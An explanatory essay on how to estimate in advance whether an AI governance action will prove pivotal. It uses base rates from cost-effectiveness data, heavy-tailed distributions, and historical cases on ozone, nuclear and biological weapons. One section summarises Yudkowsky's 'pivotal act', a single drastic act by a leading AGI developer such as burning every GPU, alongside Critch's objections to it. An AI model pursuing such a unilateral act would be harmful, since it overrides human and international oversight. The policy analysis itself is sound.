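# How to judge in advance which AI governance actions will prove pivotal

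## What counts as a pivotal governance action

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of laws, institutions, agreements and norms through which governments, companies and others try to steer how people build and use AI. Some governance actions change the course of events, but most change little. Legislators, funders and campaigners have limited time, so they have to guess in advance which ones will matter. Their guesses go wrong if the meaning of "pivotal" changes partway through the argument.

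A governance action is a deliberate step by a government, an international body, a company or a campaign to steer how people build or use AI. The field itself is wider. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, defines it as the study and shaping of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect AI research, development, deployment and use. An action is one dated step within that territory, which somebody took and could have declined to take. Four examples:

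- the European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024 that bans some uses of AI and places duties on the makers of others;
- the United States' export rules of October 2022, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them;
- the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body that ministers set up in 2023 to test advanced models;
- the pledge by sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish how they would manage severe risks from their models.

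The release of a popular chatbot may change the history of AI more than any of these four, but it falls outside the definition because its makers did not release it to govern anything. A veto does count, since a president who blocks a bill acts as deliberately as the legislators who passed it.

One can also judge an action that nobody has yet taken, by estimating separately how likely anyone is to adopt it and how much it would change if they did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues say they believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but they acknowledge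 that the political will for it does not yet exist. They add that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make the agreement less effective. The same text might therefore be pivotal if governments adopted it this year and nearly useless if they adopted it some years later.

### Three meanings of "pivotal"

People who call an action pivotal may mean that it made the difference: without it, the outcome would have been other than it was. They may mean that it was a turning point, an event that later historians treat as the place where one period gave way to another. Or they may mean that it was a big bet, an action whose expected effect was large when somebody took it. (The expected effect is the sum of all the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability.)

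Saying that an action made the difference means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened had nobody taken the action. The situation would usually have changed even without the action. For example, a government that restricted an export in 2022 might otherwise have done so in 2023, or an ally might have done so before then. In that case, the 2022 restriction made at most a year's difference.

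*Turning points* (2008), a short blog essay on the philosophy of history, gives the clearest definition of a turning point, as a single event that pushes a person, firm, nation or other system out of a stable pattern and into a different one that is hard to leave. The essay's candidate is the New Deal, which set American policy on a new course and narrowed what later governments could choose. Its counterexample is Nguyen Van Thieu's arrival in office in South Vietnam in 1967, which people announced as a new era but which left the old policies in place. A turning point in this strict sense also makes a difference, because the old pattern might have continued without it. Historians and journalists often use the phrase more loosely, for an event that marks a change already under way. Some sociologists hold that large changes come about through broad processes that a single event seldom stops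 or diverts. If so, many famous turning points are only convenient places to divide up a history. *Turning points* concludes that people living through an event cannot know whether its effects will be large and persistent, a claim to which the philosopher Arthur Danto gave a stricter form.

A big bet, by contrast, can be recognised at once, but whether an action counts as one depends on the observer's beliefs. Two careful people can read the same bill and disagree about its expected effect because they disagree about how soon much more capable systems will arrive, who will build them, and what regulators will be able to enforce. *Advanced AI Governance* calls these features of the world "strategic parameters" and treats different views of them as the cruxes between rival approaches to policy.

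An invented case shows how the three meanings can give different answers. Suppose a parliament passes, by one vote, a law that forbids anyone to train a very large AI model without a licence. Two years later, after an election, a new majority repeals the law, and developers go back to what they did before. The law made a difference for two years, since developers needed licences that they would not otherwise have needed, but nothing outlasted the repeal. Whether it was a turning point depends on the historians. One may open a chapter with the vote because the parties took up fixed positions on AI that day, and another may leave it out. The law may well have been a big bet. If an informed observer on the day gave it even odds of surviving for ten years, and thought that a law which survived that long would prevent a great deal of harm, then its expected benefit was large, even though it was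 later repealed. The one-vote margin may tempt people to call the law pivotal, but it has no bearing on any of these judgments, because it shows how easily the law could have failed to pass, not how much depended on its passing.

From here on, a pivotal action is one that makes a very large and lasting difference to outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. The licensing law does not meet this definition. Whether an action is pivotal in this sense depends on what happens in the world, so a forecast can be right or wrong about it, even though evidence about what would have happened otherwise will always be indirect. "Turning point" is a poor standard for judging early because historians apply the term afterwards, partly for storytelling reasons. "Big bet" describes what somebody knows, so events alone can never show that the description was wrong.

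The words "very large and lasting" are an important part of the definition, because almost any action makes some difference and a determined advocate can connect it to something important. For example, a law might improve trust between two governments, which might ease a later treaty, which might prevent a disaster. Even if each of these steps happens, the law may matter very little, because many other things also affect that trust. There is no natural line between large and very large, so a judge has to choose one and state it. The definition covers harmful actions as well as good ones, so a law that kept a dangerous practice in place for thirty years would be pivotal.

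### The "pivotal act" of alignment theory

A pivotal governance action differs from a "pivotal act", a term from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference even a billion years later, but in practice the term has come to mean one decisive act by an AI developer. According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people picked up the term from context and never read its definition, so confusion is likely. A legislature, a company or a group of states takes a pivotal governance action through a law, rule or agreement, and the action may do harm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a couple of years after one developer can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with the full range of human intellectual ability or more) capable of destroying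 the world, several others will be able to as well. He thinks a weak and safe system would not stop them, so the leader must use its own AGI for a single very large act that does. His stock example is burning every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI, which he offers to show how much power is required, not as a plan. Andrew Critch objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a developer with such an intention frightens its rivals into racing and taking more risks. He added that the developer doesn't have to do everything itself, since it can show influential outsiders what its systems can do and let them help to regulate. Critch later proposed a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each bring about part of the change. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be a governance action if states signed it, and it is closer to Critch's process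 than to Yudkowsky's act.

### Judging in advance and judging after the fact

Judging an action in advance, or ex ante, means using only what people knew when they took it, while judging it after the fact, or ex post, also takes into account what followed. The two judgments can differ without either being mistaken, because a good decision made under uncertainty can still turn out badly.

Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and has a one in twenty chance of winning a rule that would prevent $100 million of harm. Its expected benefit is $5 million, five times its cost. But it will probably fail, and a reviewer who looks only at the result will then call it a waste. Now suppose a regulator saves a small sum by skipping the tests on a system that has a one in ten chance of failing disastrously. There will probably be no disaster, and skipping the tests will then look like a good decision.

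People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, even when they know all the relevant odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. If 70 is the average for those who survive it, the operation raises his expected remaining years from 10 to 13.8 (0.92 × 15), so on years alone it is a good bet. Only 20 students took part, and each rated the physician's decision to operate in two versions of the story, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people and showed each of them a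 single version, with either the physician or the patient making the choice. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 participants who said that the outcome should not count, the gap was smaller, at 1.71 against 0.96. The experiment used only one medical story. It also had no group that rated the decision without hearing the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them. Still, anyone who draws lessons from past laws and treaties risks judging those decisions by their results, in addition to the risk of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was.

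Baron and Hershey still see two legitimate uses for outcomes as evidence. First, an outcome can reflect information that the decision maker had and the judge lacks. If a minister gambles on a treaty after reading secret intelligence and the gamble pays off, an outsider has some reason to think her odds were better than they looked. Second, people can learn probabilities from the outcomes of many similar decisions. Someone who doesn't know the mix of red and black cards in a deck can learn about it by drawing cards, though he learns little from just one.

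The base rate for a governance action is the share of comparable past actions that proved pivotal. If 6 of 200 comparable laws had proved pivotal, to use invented figures, a judge would start from a base rate of 3% before reading the new bill. The hard part in practice is deciding which past actions are comparable. That set of actions is called the reference class.

A base rate gives the frequency of pivotal actions but not the size of their effects. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few cases account for much of the total. Book sales are an example, since one author among a thousand may have sold more copies than the other 999 together. If ten laws each do 1 unit of good and an eleventh does 90, the average is about 9, and a judge who expects the average from every law will overestimate ten of them and greatly underestimate the eleventh. If the effects of governance actions follow this pattern,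 "probably not pivotal" is the right first guess about nearly every action, but missing the rare exception is still the worst mistake.

### The steps of the judgement

1. State the claim. Name the action, the outcome that it should change, the size of change that would count as very large, and the date by which it should show. For the licensing law the claim might run: "In ten years no developer in the country trains a very large model without an outside check, and without this law most would."
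2. Set a base rate from comparable actions, and ask how unequal their effects were.
3. Compare the action with past cases, including actions that looked promising and came to nothing, and use only what people knew at the time.
4. Estimate the effect in parts: how much the action would change in a given year, how long the change would last, and how much of it would have come anyway.
5. Correct the estimate. Pull it back towards the base rate, further where the evidence is weaker, and allow for the chance that the action does serious harm.
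6. Write the result down as a probability with a date on it, so that somebody else can check it later.

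## Starting from how unequal the effects of public actions are

The base rate of pivotal actions depends on how unequal the effects are within the reference class. If all laws did about the same amount of good, none would be pivotal. AI governance is too new for anyone to have measured this inequality, so estimates have to come from fields where economists have compared many programmes on one scale.

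### What the measurements show

The best-known comparison, *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013), ranks 108 health interventions from a 2006 compendium by how much illness each one prevents per $1,000. It measures illness in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which are the years of life a condition takes away plus a severity weight times the years people live with it. If deafness has a weight of a third, ten years of deafness followed by death five years early comes to 5 + 10 × 0.333, or 8.33 DALYs.

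The interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5, so moving money from the median intervention to the best one would buy about 60 times as much health. If a donor funded all 108 equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. Ord warns that these are estimates and that the true values may vary less. But even if the best intervention were a tenth as effective as estimated, and the worst ten times more effective, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst.

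Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern in other fields in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?*, a 2023 review for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. For each dataset, he compared the average of the best 2.5% of options with the median, which is what a typical option achieves, and with the mean, which is what someone who picks at random can expect.

| What the dataset compares | Best 2.5% as a multiple of the median | Best 2.5% as a multiple of the mean |
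|---|---|---|
| Health in poorer countries, 2006 compendium | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poorer countries, 2017 edition | 38 | 10 |
| World Health Organization estimates, average costs | 25 | 10 |
| World Health Organization estimates, incremental costs | 93 | 16 |
| Public health in the UK, about 200 options | 120 | 15 |
| US social programmes with positive returns | 68 | 16 |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries, 41 options | 220 | 20 |
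| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions, about 20 options | 18 | 8 |
| US school programmes | 21 | 6 |
| UK education | 2.3 | 2.2 |

According to Todd's summary of the main datasets, the top 2.5% of interventions are roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median and 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean. Two of the datasets are very small, so their top 2.5% amounts to one of 41 schooling programmes and less than one of 20 climate measures.

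Narrow sets of actions vary less in effectiveness than broad ones. Among US criminal justice reforms, the best 2.5% returned only about three to four times the mean. The best of 19 methods for getting people to vote produced 3.2 times as many votes per dollar as the median. Small sets often lack outliers simply because they are small, but Todd would also expect less spread when the options all tackle one problem. We should therefore expect less inequality when comparing an AI licensing bill only with other licensing laws than when comparing it with everything governments do.

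The dataset on US social programmes is the closest of these to governance. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy compiled about 370 cost-benefit analyses covering criminal justice, higher education, substance use and other areas. About 70 of the programmes, or 19%, left people worse off. The median harmful programme did 80 cents of damage for each dollar it cost, and the worst 2.5% of harmful programmes averaged $140 of damage per dollar. The mean across all programmes was still positive. Harm was rare in the health data, so a base rate drawn only from health programmes would make public action look safer than it is.

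### From a spread to a base rate

Most of these datasets look roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the effects follow a bell curve. There is a reason to expect this shape when an effect is a product of several factors: the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent parts tend towards a bell curve. For example, a safety law's benefit depends on how well it covers the right systems, how well regulators enforce it, and how hard it is for developers to get round it. Weak enforcement scales down the whole benefit.

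A single number, σ, sets how unequal a lognormal distribution is. It is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the effects. Two formulas follow from it:

- The share of the total effect that belongs to the top fraction p of actions is Φ(σ − z). Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that a fraction p of draws exceed, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x.
- The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median.

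The first formula works because weighting each action by its effect shifts the bell curve of logarithms to the right by σ standard deviations. The top group's share of the total is the fraction of the shifted curve above the cut-off z.

An 80/20 split like the one Ord found is enough to determine σ. For the top 20%, z is 0.84, and Φ(σ − 0.84) equals 0.8 when σ − 0.84 is also 0.84. That makes σ about 1.7, and the rest follows:

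- The top 20% hold Φ(0.86), or 80%, of the total.
- The top 2.5% hold Φ(−0.26), or 40%, which makes them 16 times as effective as the mean.
- The top 1% hold Φ(−0.63), or 27%.
- The mean is e^1.445, or 4.2, times the median.

In the 2006 health data, the mean was about 4.6 times the median and the top 2.5% were 11 times the mean, so the curve fits the middle well but somewhat overestimates the top. Todd also gives the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms for each dataset, which can be multiplied by 2.3 to get σ. This gives 1.6 for the US social programmes with positive returns, 1.4 for the climate measures and 2.2 for the 2006 health data. The health figure is higher probably because a few nearly worthless treatments stretch the lower end.

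Suppose the judge calls an effect "very large" if it is more than ten times the mean effect of comparable actions. If effects follow a lognormal curve, the share of actions with effects above k times the mean is 1 − Φ(ln k/σ + σ/2). With k = 10 and σ = 1.7, the term in brackets is 2.20, which gives a base rate of 1.4%, or about one action in 73. If the curve describes only the helpful actions, and 19% of all actions do harm, the base rate falls to 1.1%.

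This figure hardly depends on the exact value of σ, provided that the spread is wide. The share of actions above ten times the mean is highest when σ is 2.15, at only 1.6%. A more unequal lognormal distribution doesn't put many more actions above the bar, because it concentrates the total in fewer of them. The choice of bar matters more. At five times the mean, the highest share is 3.6%. Whatever the shape of the distribution, if no action does harm, at most one in ten can reach ten times the mean, because otherwise their effects would add up to more than the total.

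### Why the measured spread differs from the one a forecaster faces

These datasets record how programmes turned out, but a forecaster has to choose among programmes whose results are unknown. Todd illustrates the difference with 1,000 lottery tickets, one of which wins. The tickets are all worth the same before the draw, but their values differ enormously afterwards.

Measurement error also widens the measured spread. If the true σ for a set of programmes is 1.3, and each estimate is off by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.1 (a typical error of about threefold), the measured σ will be √(1.3² + 1.1²), or 1.7. The programmes that look best will do so partly because their effects were overestimated.

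Mosquito nets show how large the correction can be. The 2006 compendium put them at 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a life for under $5,000 in some countries. Todd converts that to about 6 DALYs per $1,000, roughly a fifteenth of the 2006 figure. He thinks donors had already taken some of the best opportunities, but that errors in the original estimate explain most of the fall. GiveWell still ranked the foundation among its most cost-effective charities, so nets were a good programme, but the 2006 estimate greatly overstated how good.

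For these reasons, Todd guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable options are really about 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and he thinks the lower end is more likely. If the effects are lognormally distributed, that range implies a σ between about 0.5 and 1.3. At 1.3, about 0.8% of actions are more than ten times as good as the mean, and at 0.5 practically none are.

However, the datasets also understate the spread, because trials seldom cover lobbying, advocacy or basic research, and Todd believes that many of the most valuable philanthropic projects were of these kinds. He would widen the spread by a further factor of 2 to 10 to include them, so that the best options in a field do about 10 times as much good as the mean, and perhaps 100 times. He says that he based this factor on his impression of the estimates people have made for such work, so it deserves much less weight than the rest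 of his review. The upper figure also cannot apply to the top 2.5% as a group if no option does harm, because a fortieth of the options can then average at most 40 times the mean. Only the best 1% or fewer could average 100 times.

Smallpox eradication is a good example of what the tables miss. Ord puts its cost at about $1.5 billion and the lives saved at more than 100 million, which is under $15 a life and better than anything in the compendium. But as Todd points out, nobody knew at the start that eradication would succeed, so its expected value was lower than its measured value. A forecaster who uses smallpox to argue for a wide spread is relying on a case already known to have succeeded.

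### Evidence from public budgets

Budgets are closer to governance than health programmes are, since they record what governments decided. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) compared budgets across countries and proposed that budget changes follow a power law. This means that each tenfold increase in the size of a change cuts its frequency by the same factor, however large the changes become. Most changes would then be small, and a few would be enormous. The finding supports punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy moves in small steps for long periods and then shifts abruptly.

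Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, retested the claim on 204 budget changes that Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones had used in a later paper. The changes are certainly unequal. In total outlays, the gap between the smallest and largest changes is about 30 times the gap between the smallest and the median. Fatke's doubts are about the exact shape of the distribution.

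Unequal budget changes are not enough to show that the effects of government actions are unequal. A large rise in spending may achieve little, while a rule that costs the treasury almost nothing, such as an export restriction, can reshape an industry. Many large changes also have causes outside the budget process. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) found three periods of steady exponential growth in US federal spending from 1791 to 2010, separated by critical junctures tied to wars or economic collapse. If a war doubles a budget, the doubling is poor evidence that any legislator's decision made a difference. The budget data do show that large departures from existing policy are rare, which is consistent with a low base rate of pivotal actions, but not which departures did any good. Scholars' ratings of how significant US statutes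 proved to be are a closer measure, although a significant law can also be a bad one.

### The shape of the extreme tail

Whether effects follow a lognormal distribution or a power law matters little for ordinary actions but a great deal for the rarest ones. Both can produce the same 80/20 split. In a power law, the top fraction p of actions accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total effect, where a sets how fast the tail thins out. An 80/20 split requires a to be about 1.16. The top 1% of actions then account for 53% of the total effect, compared with 27% in the lognormal distribution. The table shows how often an action would reach a given size under each distribution.

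| Size of effect | Lognormal, σ = 1.7 | Power law with the same 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 times the mean | 1 in 73 | 1 in 140 |
| At least 100 times the mean | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 2,100 |
| At least 1,000 times the mean | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 30,000 |

The power law implies fewer moderately large effects and far more extreme ones than the other estimate. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 70 at 1,000 times the mean.

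It is seldom possible to tell from data whether a distribution follows a power law or another heavy-tailed curve. Researchers used to plot size against frequency on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line, but other heavy-tailed distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, replaced the plot with a test. They fit a power law to the data and measure the largest gap between the fitted curve and the observations. Then they draw a thousand or more artificial datasets from the fitted curve, refit each one, and count how often its gap is larger than the real one. They rule out the power law if that happens in 10% of cases or fewer. Passing the test does not confirm the power law, so they also compare its fit with that of other distributions.

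They applied this to 24 datasets, among them deaths in wars, deaths in terrorist attacks and sales of books. They could rule out the lognormal distribution for only one, the sizes of web connections at a research laboratory. In an earlier version of the paper, they drew artificial data from a lognormal distribution and found that the test needed about 300 observations to reject a power law, though the number depended strongly on where they took the tail to begin. Fatke had between 48 and 69 observations in the tail of each of his three budget series. The power law passed the test in all three, but a lognormal curve fitted about equally well, and he concluded that the data were probably too sparse to decide between them.

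The same will be true of governance actions for a long time. The answer doesn't matter for most bills, because nobody claims that they will do 1,000 times as much good as the average law. But advocates sometimes justify a proposal by a small chance of an enormous effect, as they might with the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to halt work on superintelligence. For such a proposal, the choice of curve can change the starting probability many times over, so a careful judge calculates the probability under both curves and reports the difference.

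### Whether the figures carry over to AI governance

Almost all these figures measure benefit per dollar, but an action is pivotal because of its total effect. Todd found that dividing by cost widened the spread in the datasets he checked. AidGrade, a database of development programmes, reports effect sizes without costs, and they roughly follow a bell curve with a slightly heavier upper tail. Some of the inequality in the tables may therefore come from differences in cost, which have little to do with whether a law is pivotal.

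AidGrade's measure, however, gives a programme that cures a fifth of patients of the common cold the same score as one that cures a fifth of patients of cancer. It also leaves out how many people a programme reaches, and laws vary far more in reach than trials do. A city's rule on facial recognition may affect a few thousand people, while an export rule may affect every developer in a large country. Differences in reach could make the total effects of laws very unequal even if their effects per person were similar.

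The measured programmes are also a selected sample, because someone thought each one promising enough to pay for a study of it. Legislatures pass many measures that nobody expects to do much. A full list of governance actions would therefore have a larger share of cases near zero than the tables do, which would lower the median without changing the largest effects.

Richard Ngo wrote up a debate with Ben Pace over whether people who want to reduce the risk of human extinction should go into AI policy. Pace argues that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution, so talented people should look for unusual, high-variance strategies. He thinks AI policy is a poor place to find big wins or learn how to look for them, though he says he has spent no more than 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy careers.

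Ngo replies that success differs from impact. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, and Leibniz would have supplied the calculus without Newton. Extreme fortunes are therefore weak evidence that the people who made them had an extreme impact. He thinks governments are a better place to look for such impact, because of their scale and their power to compel, and that a single law can have extreme effects. His examples include the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet, both of which relied on governments. He picked these successes from memory and did not count the government programmes that failed, so they show that a large effect is possible but are little evidence of how often one occurs.

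Their disagreement also comes from different views about AI. Ngo expects researchers to find a technical way to make AI safe, but thinks it would need careful oversight, which may not happen. Pace doubts they will find one, but expects people to apply it well if they do. So the two could agree on how much the effects of past laws varied and still disagree about how much an AI law could achieve.

Some of the dispute over whether policy is heavy-tailed is about definitions. *Collection of existing material on ‘impact being heavy-tailed’*, a forum list, gives eight different definitions of a heavy tail. A lognormal distribution meets some of them but fails the one that requires infinite variance. Someone who says that policy is not heavy-tailed may mean only that its rare successes are less extreme than a power law would allow.

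*Do power laws drive politics?*, a forum post, suggests that 20% of political actions may produce 80% of the results. It cites cases such as George W. Bush's programme against AIDS and land reform in East Asia after the Second World War, but calls its evidence mostly anecdotal. One reply accepts that the effects of policies may be very unequal but denies that this makes political effort effective. In a crowded dispute, work for one side can provoke equal work for the other, so an extra campaigner may change nothing even if the law at stake is pivotal. Another reply points out that the usual power law covers only positive values, while political choices can be disastrous. It proposes modelling first the chance that a decision does good or harm, then the size of the effect in either direction. The US social programmes fit that model fairly well, since the effects of the harmful ones were about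 as unequal as those of the helpful ones.

If nothing particular is known about an AI governance action, these figures support a starting probability of around 1% that it does at least ten times as much good as the average action of its kind. At that rate, a list of 200 actions would contain two such actions on average and have about a 13% chance of containing none. The measured spread is too wide in some respects and too narrow in others, but if effects are lognormal, a wider spread could raise the probability to at most 1.6%. The share that proves pivotal should be lower, because some of these large effects will fade or would have come about anyway. A judge who starts at 10% needs a reason to think that this class of action differs from all the ones in the tables.

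## Collecting the known pivotal cases and the failures beside them

The 1% starting figure comes mostly from programmes in health, schooling and social policy. People who expect more of rules on dangerous technology are usually thinking of a few famous successes: the treaty that protected the ozone layer, the treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, the American programme that dismantled Soviet missiles, and the conference at which biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Each can be paired with a comparable action that achieved little. Comparing the pairs shows how strong the case for each success is, but we can't estimate a base rate without also counting the many actions that few people remember.

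### Ozone and climate

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. By 1979 scientists predicted that ozone would fall by 15–18% if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere, and in 1985 a British team reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments promised to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This compromise would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without reversing it. Governments then tightened the treaty through a series of amendments until most production stopped. Chlorine near the ground peaked in 1993, and scientists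 expect the Antarctic hole to disappear around 2050.

The best-known estimate of what the treaty prevented is the "world avoided" simulation in *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009), which assumes that production of ozone-destroying gases grew by 3% a year from 1974. Compared with 1980, the simulated world has lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern summer.

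The 67% reflects the absence of much more than the treaty. Newman and colleagues assumed that Molina and Rowland's early warning had never come, so their scenario also leaves out the 1978 American ban on most CFC spray cans. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. With growth of 3% a year, Newman and colleagues' upper stratosphere reaches 9 parts per billion of chlorine in about 2019. Michael Prather and colleagues, who assumed growth of about 7%, had reached that level in about 2002, and Olaf Morgenstern and colleagues put it at about 2030. Three per cent was cautious by the standards of the time, since CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year before 1974.

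In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) simulated a shorter period without the protocol. They let production of ozone-depleting chemicals grow by 3% a year only from 1987, stopped in 2013, and used the weather that actually occurred. In this simulation, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the Arctic would have had a deep hole in 2011. Ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. Annual sunburning radiation would have been 8–12% higher in the most populated parts of Australia and New Zealand. Chipperfield and colleagues also criticise the longer simulations because they think it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing until mid-century without some policy action as evidence of damage mounted. Their own scenario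 is easier to believe because it covers only 26 years, but it still assumes that no government would have acted alone in that time.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries made their early cuts largely for their own sakes, so the treaty mostly recorded reductions that were already coming. Industry may also have made a deal likely. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, companies were leading the development of substitutes, which pushed the United States to lead the talks. If so, the fair comparison is with a world where rich countries phase out CFCs somewhat later and some poorer ones carry on. Neither simulation covers that world. The treaty probably still made a large difference by that comparison, because its members set up a fund to help poorer countries switch and restricted trade in CFCs with countries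 that stayed outside. It also limited global warming, which few people were aiming at in 1987, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. Later modelling, reported in Cosmos' *CFC ban slowed climate change*, put the extra warming without the treaty at 2.5°C by 2100.

Diplomats used much the same design for climate change ten years later. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, over 2008–2012. There was a public warning months before the conference, when the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound rich countries and left developing ones without commitments. The United States never ratified the protocol, Canada withdrew in 2011, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

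Even so, Kyoto had some effect. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it cut domestic emissions in the countries with targets by about 7%. But those countries also imported more goods whose manufacture caused emissions elsewhere, so the total emissions from what they consumed did not fall. Defenders reply that Kyoto gave governments practice with carbon markets and emissions accounting, which outlasted it. If these effects last long enough, Kyoto might one day come off the list of failures.

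### Two attempts to control nuclear weapons

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work. The authority would punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but Soviet diplomats wanted a ban on the bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

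BlueDot Impact's compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* draws the lesson from this period that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. The Baruch Plan became American policy, but it also needed Soviet agreement. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier draft, thought at the time that Baruch's terms on punishment and the veto would make Soviet acceptance almost impossible. Historians still disagree about whether a softer offer could have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, which suggests that a softer offer would have failed too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that states often use such negotiations to compete with each other, and that a shortage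 of Soviet documents makes particular talks hard to judge.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required less. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian plants, while the five that had tested weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In the best-known forecast from the time, President Kennedy said in 1963 that he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. By 1975 six states had tested a nuclear device and Israel had probably built one in secret. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

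People usually cite the gap between the twenty nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine as evidence that the treaty was pivotal. This is weak evidence, because Kennedy's figure was a warning, not a tested forecast. Many states also had other reasons to hold back. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and in the 1970s Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues that few leaders ever want a bomb strongly enough to order one, which would explain the small number of nuclear states without the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested the treaty's effect in 2016. They accounted for the greater likelihood that states with little interest in a bomb would join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue one. That is better evidence for the treaty than the forecast, although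 the treaty did not stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme as a member, or North Korea from leaving in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later.

### Soviet weapons, before and after the collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left more than 3,000 long-range nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pass a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the new states transport, store and destroy these and other weapons. A larger plan had collapsed weeks earlier because many members of Congress expected voters to resent aid to Moscow. By the end of 1996 all three countries had sent their warheads to Russia, and over the following years the programme paid to destroy missiles, bombers and submarines.

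The warheads might have left Ukraine anyway. Russia kept control of the launch codes, the weapons were costly to maintain, and both Washington and Moscow pressed Ukraine to give them up. In exchange, Ukraine also obtained reactor fuel, debt relief and security assurances. The money may have mattered most for speed, because Ukraine insisted it could not afford to dismantle the weapons by itself. Critics in Congress objected that every dollar spent on Russia's old weapons freed a Russian dollar for new ones. They also had examples of waste, such as the nearly $100 million the Pentagon spent on a plant to destroy rocket fuel that Russia had meanwhile used for space launches. Nobody has a model like the "world avoided" for these weapons, so the case rests on judging how likely a warhead would have been to be stolen, sold or kept.

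The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then secretly expanded their own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

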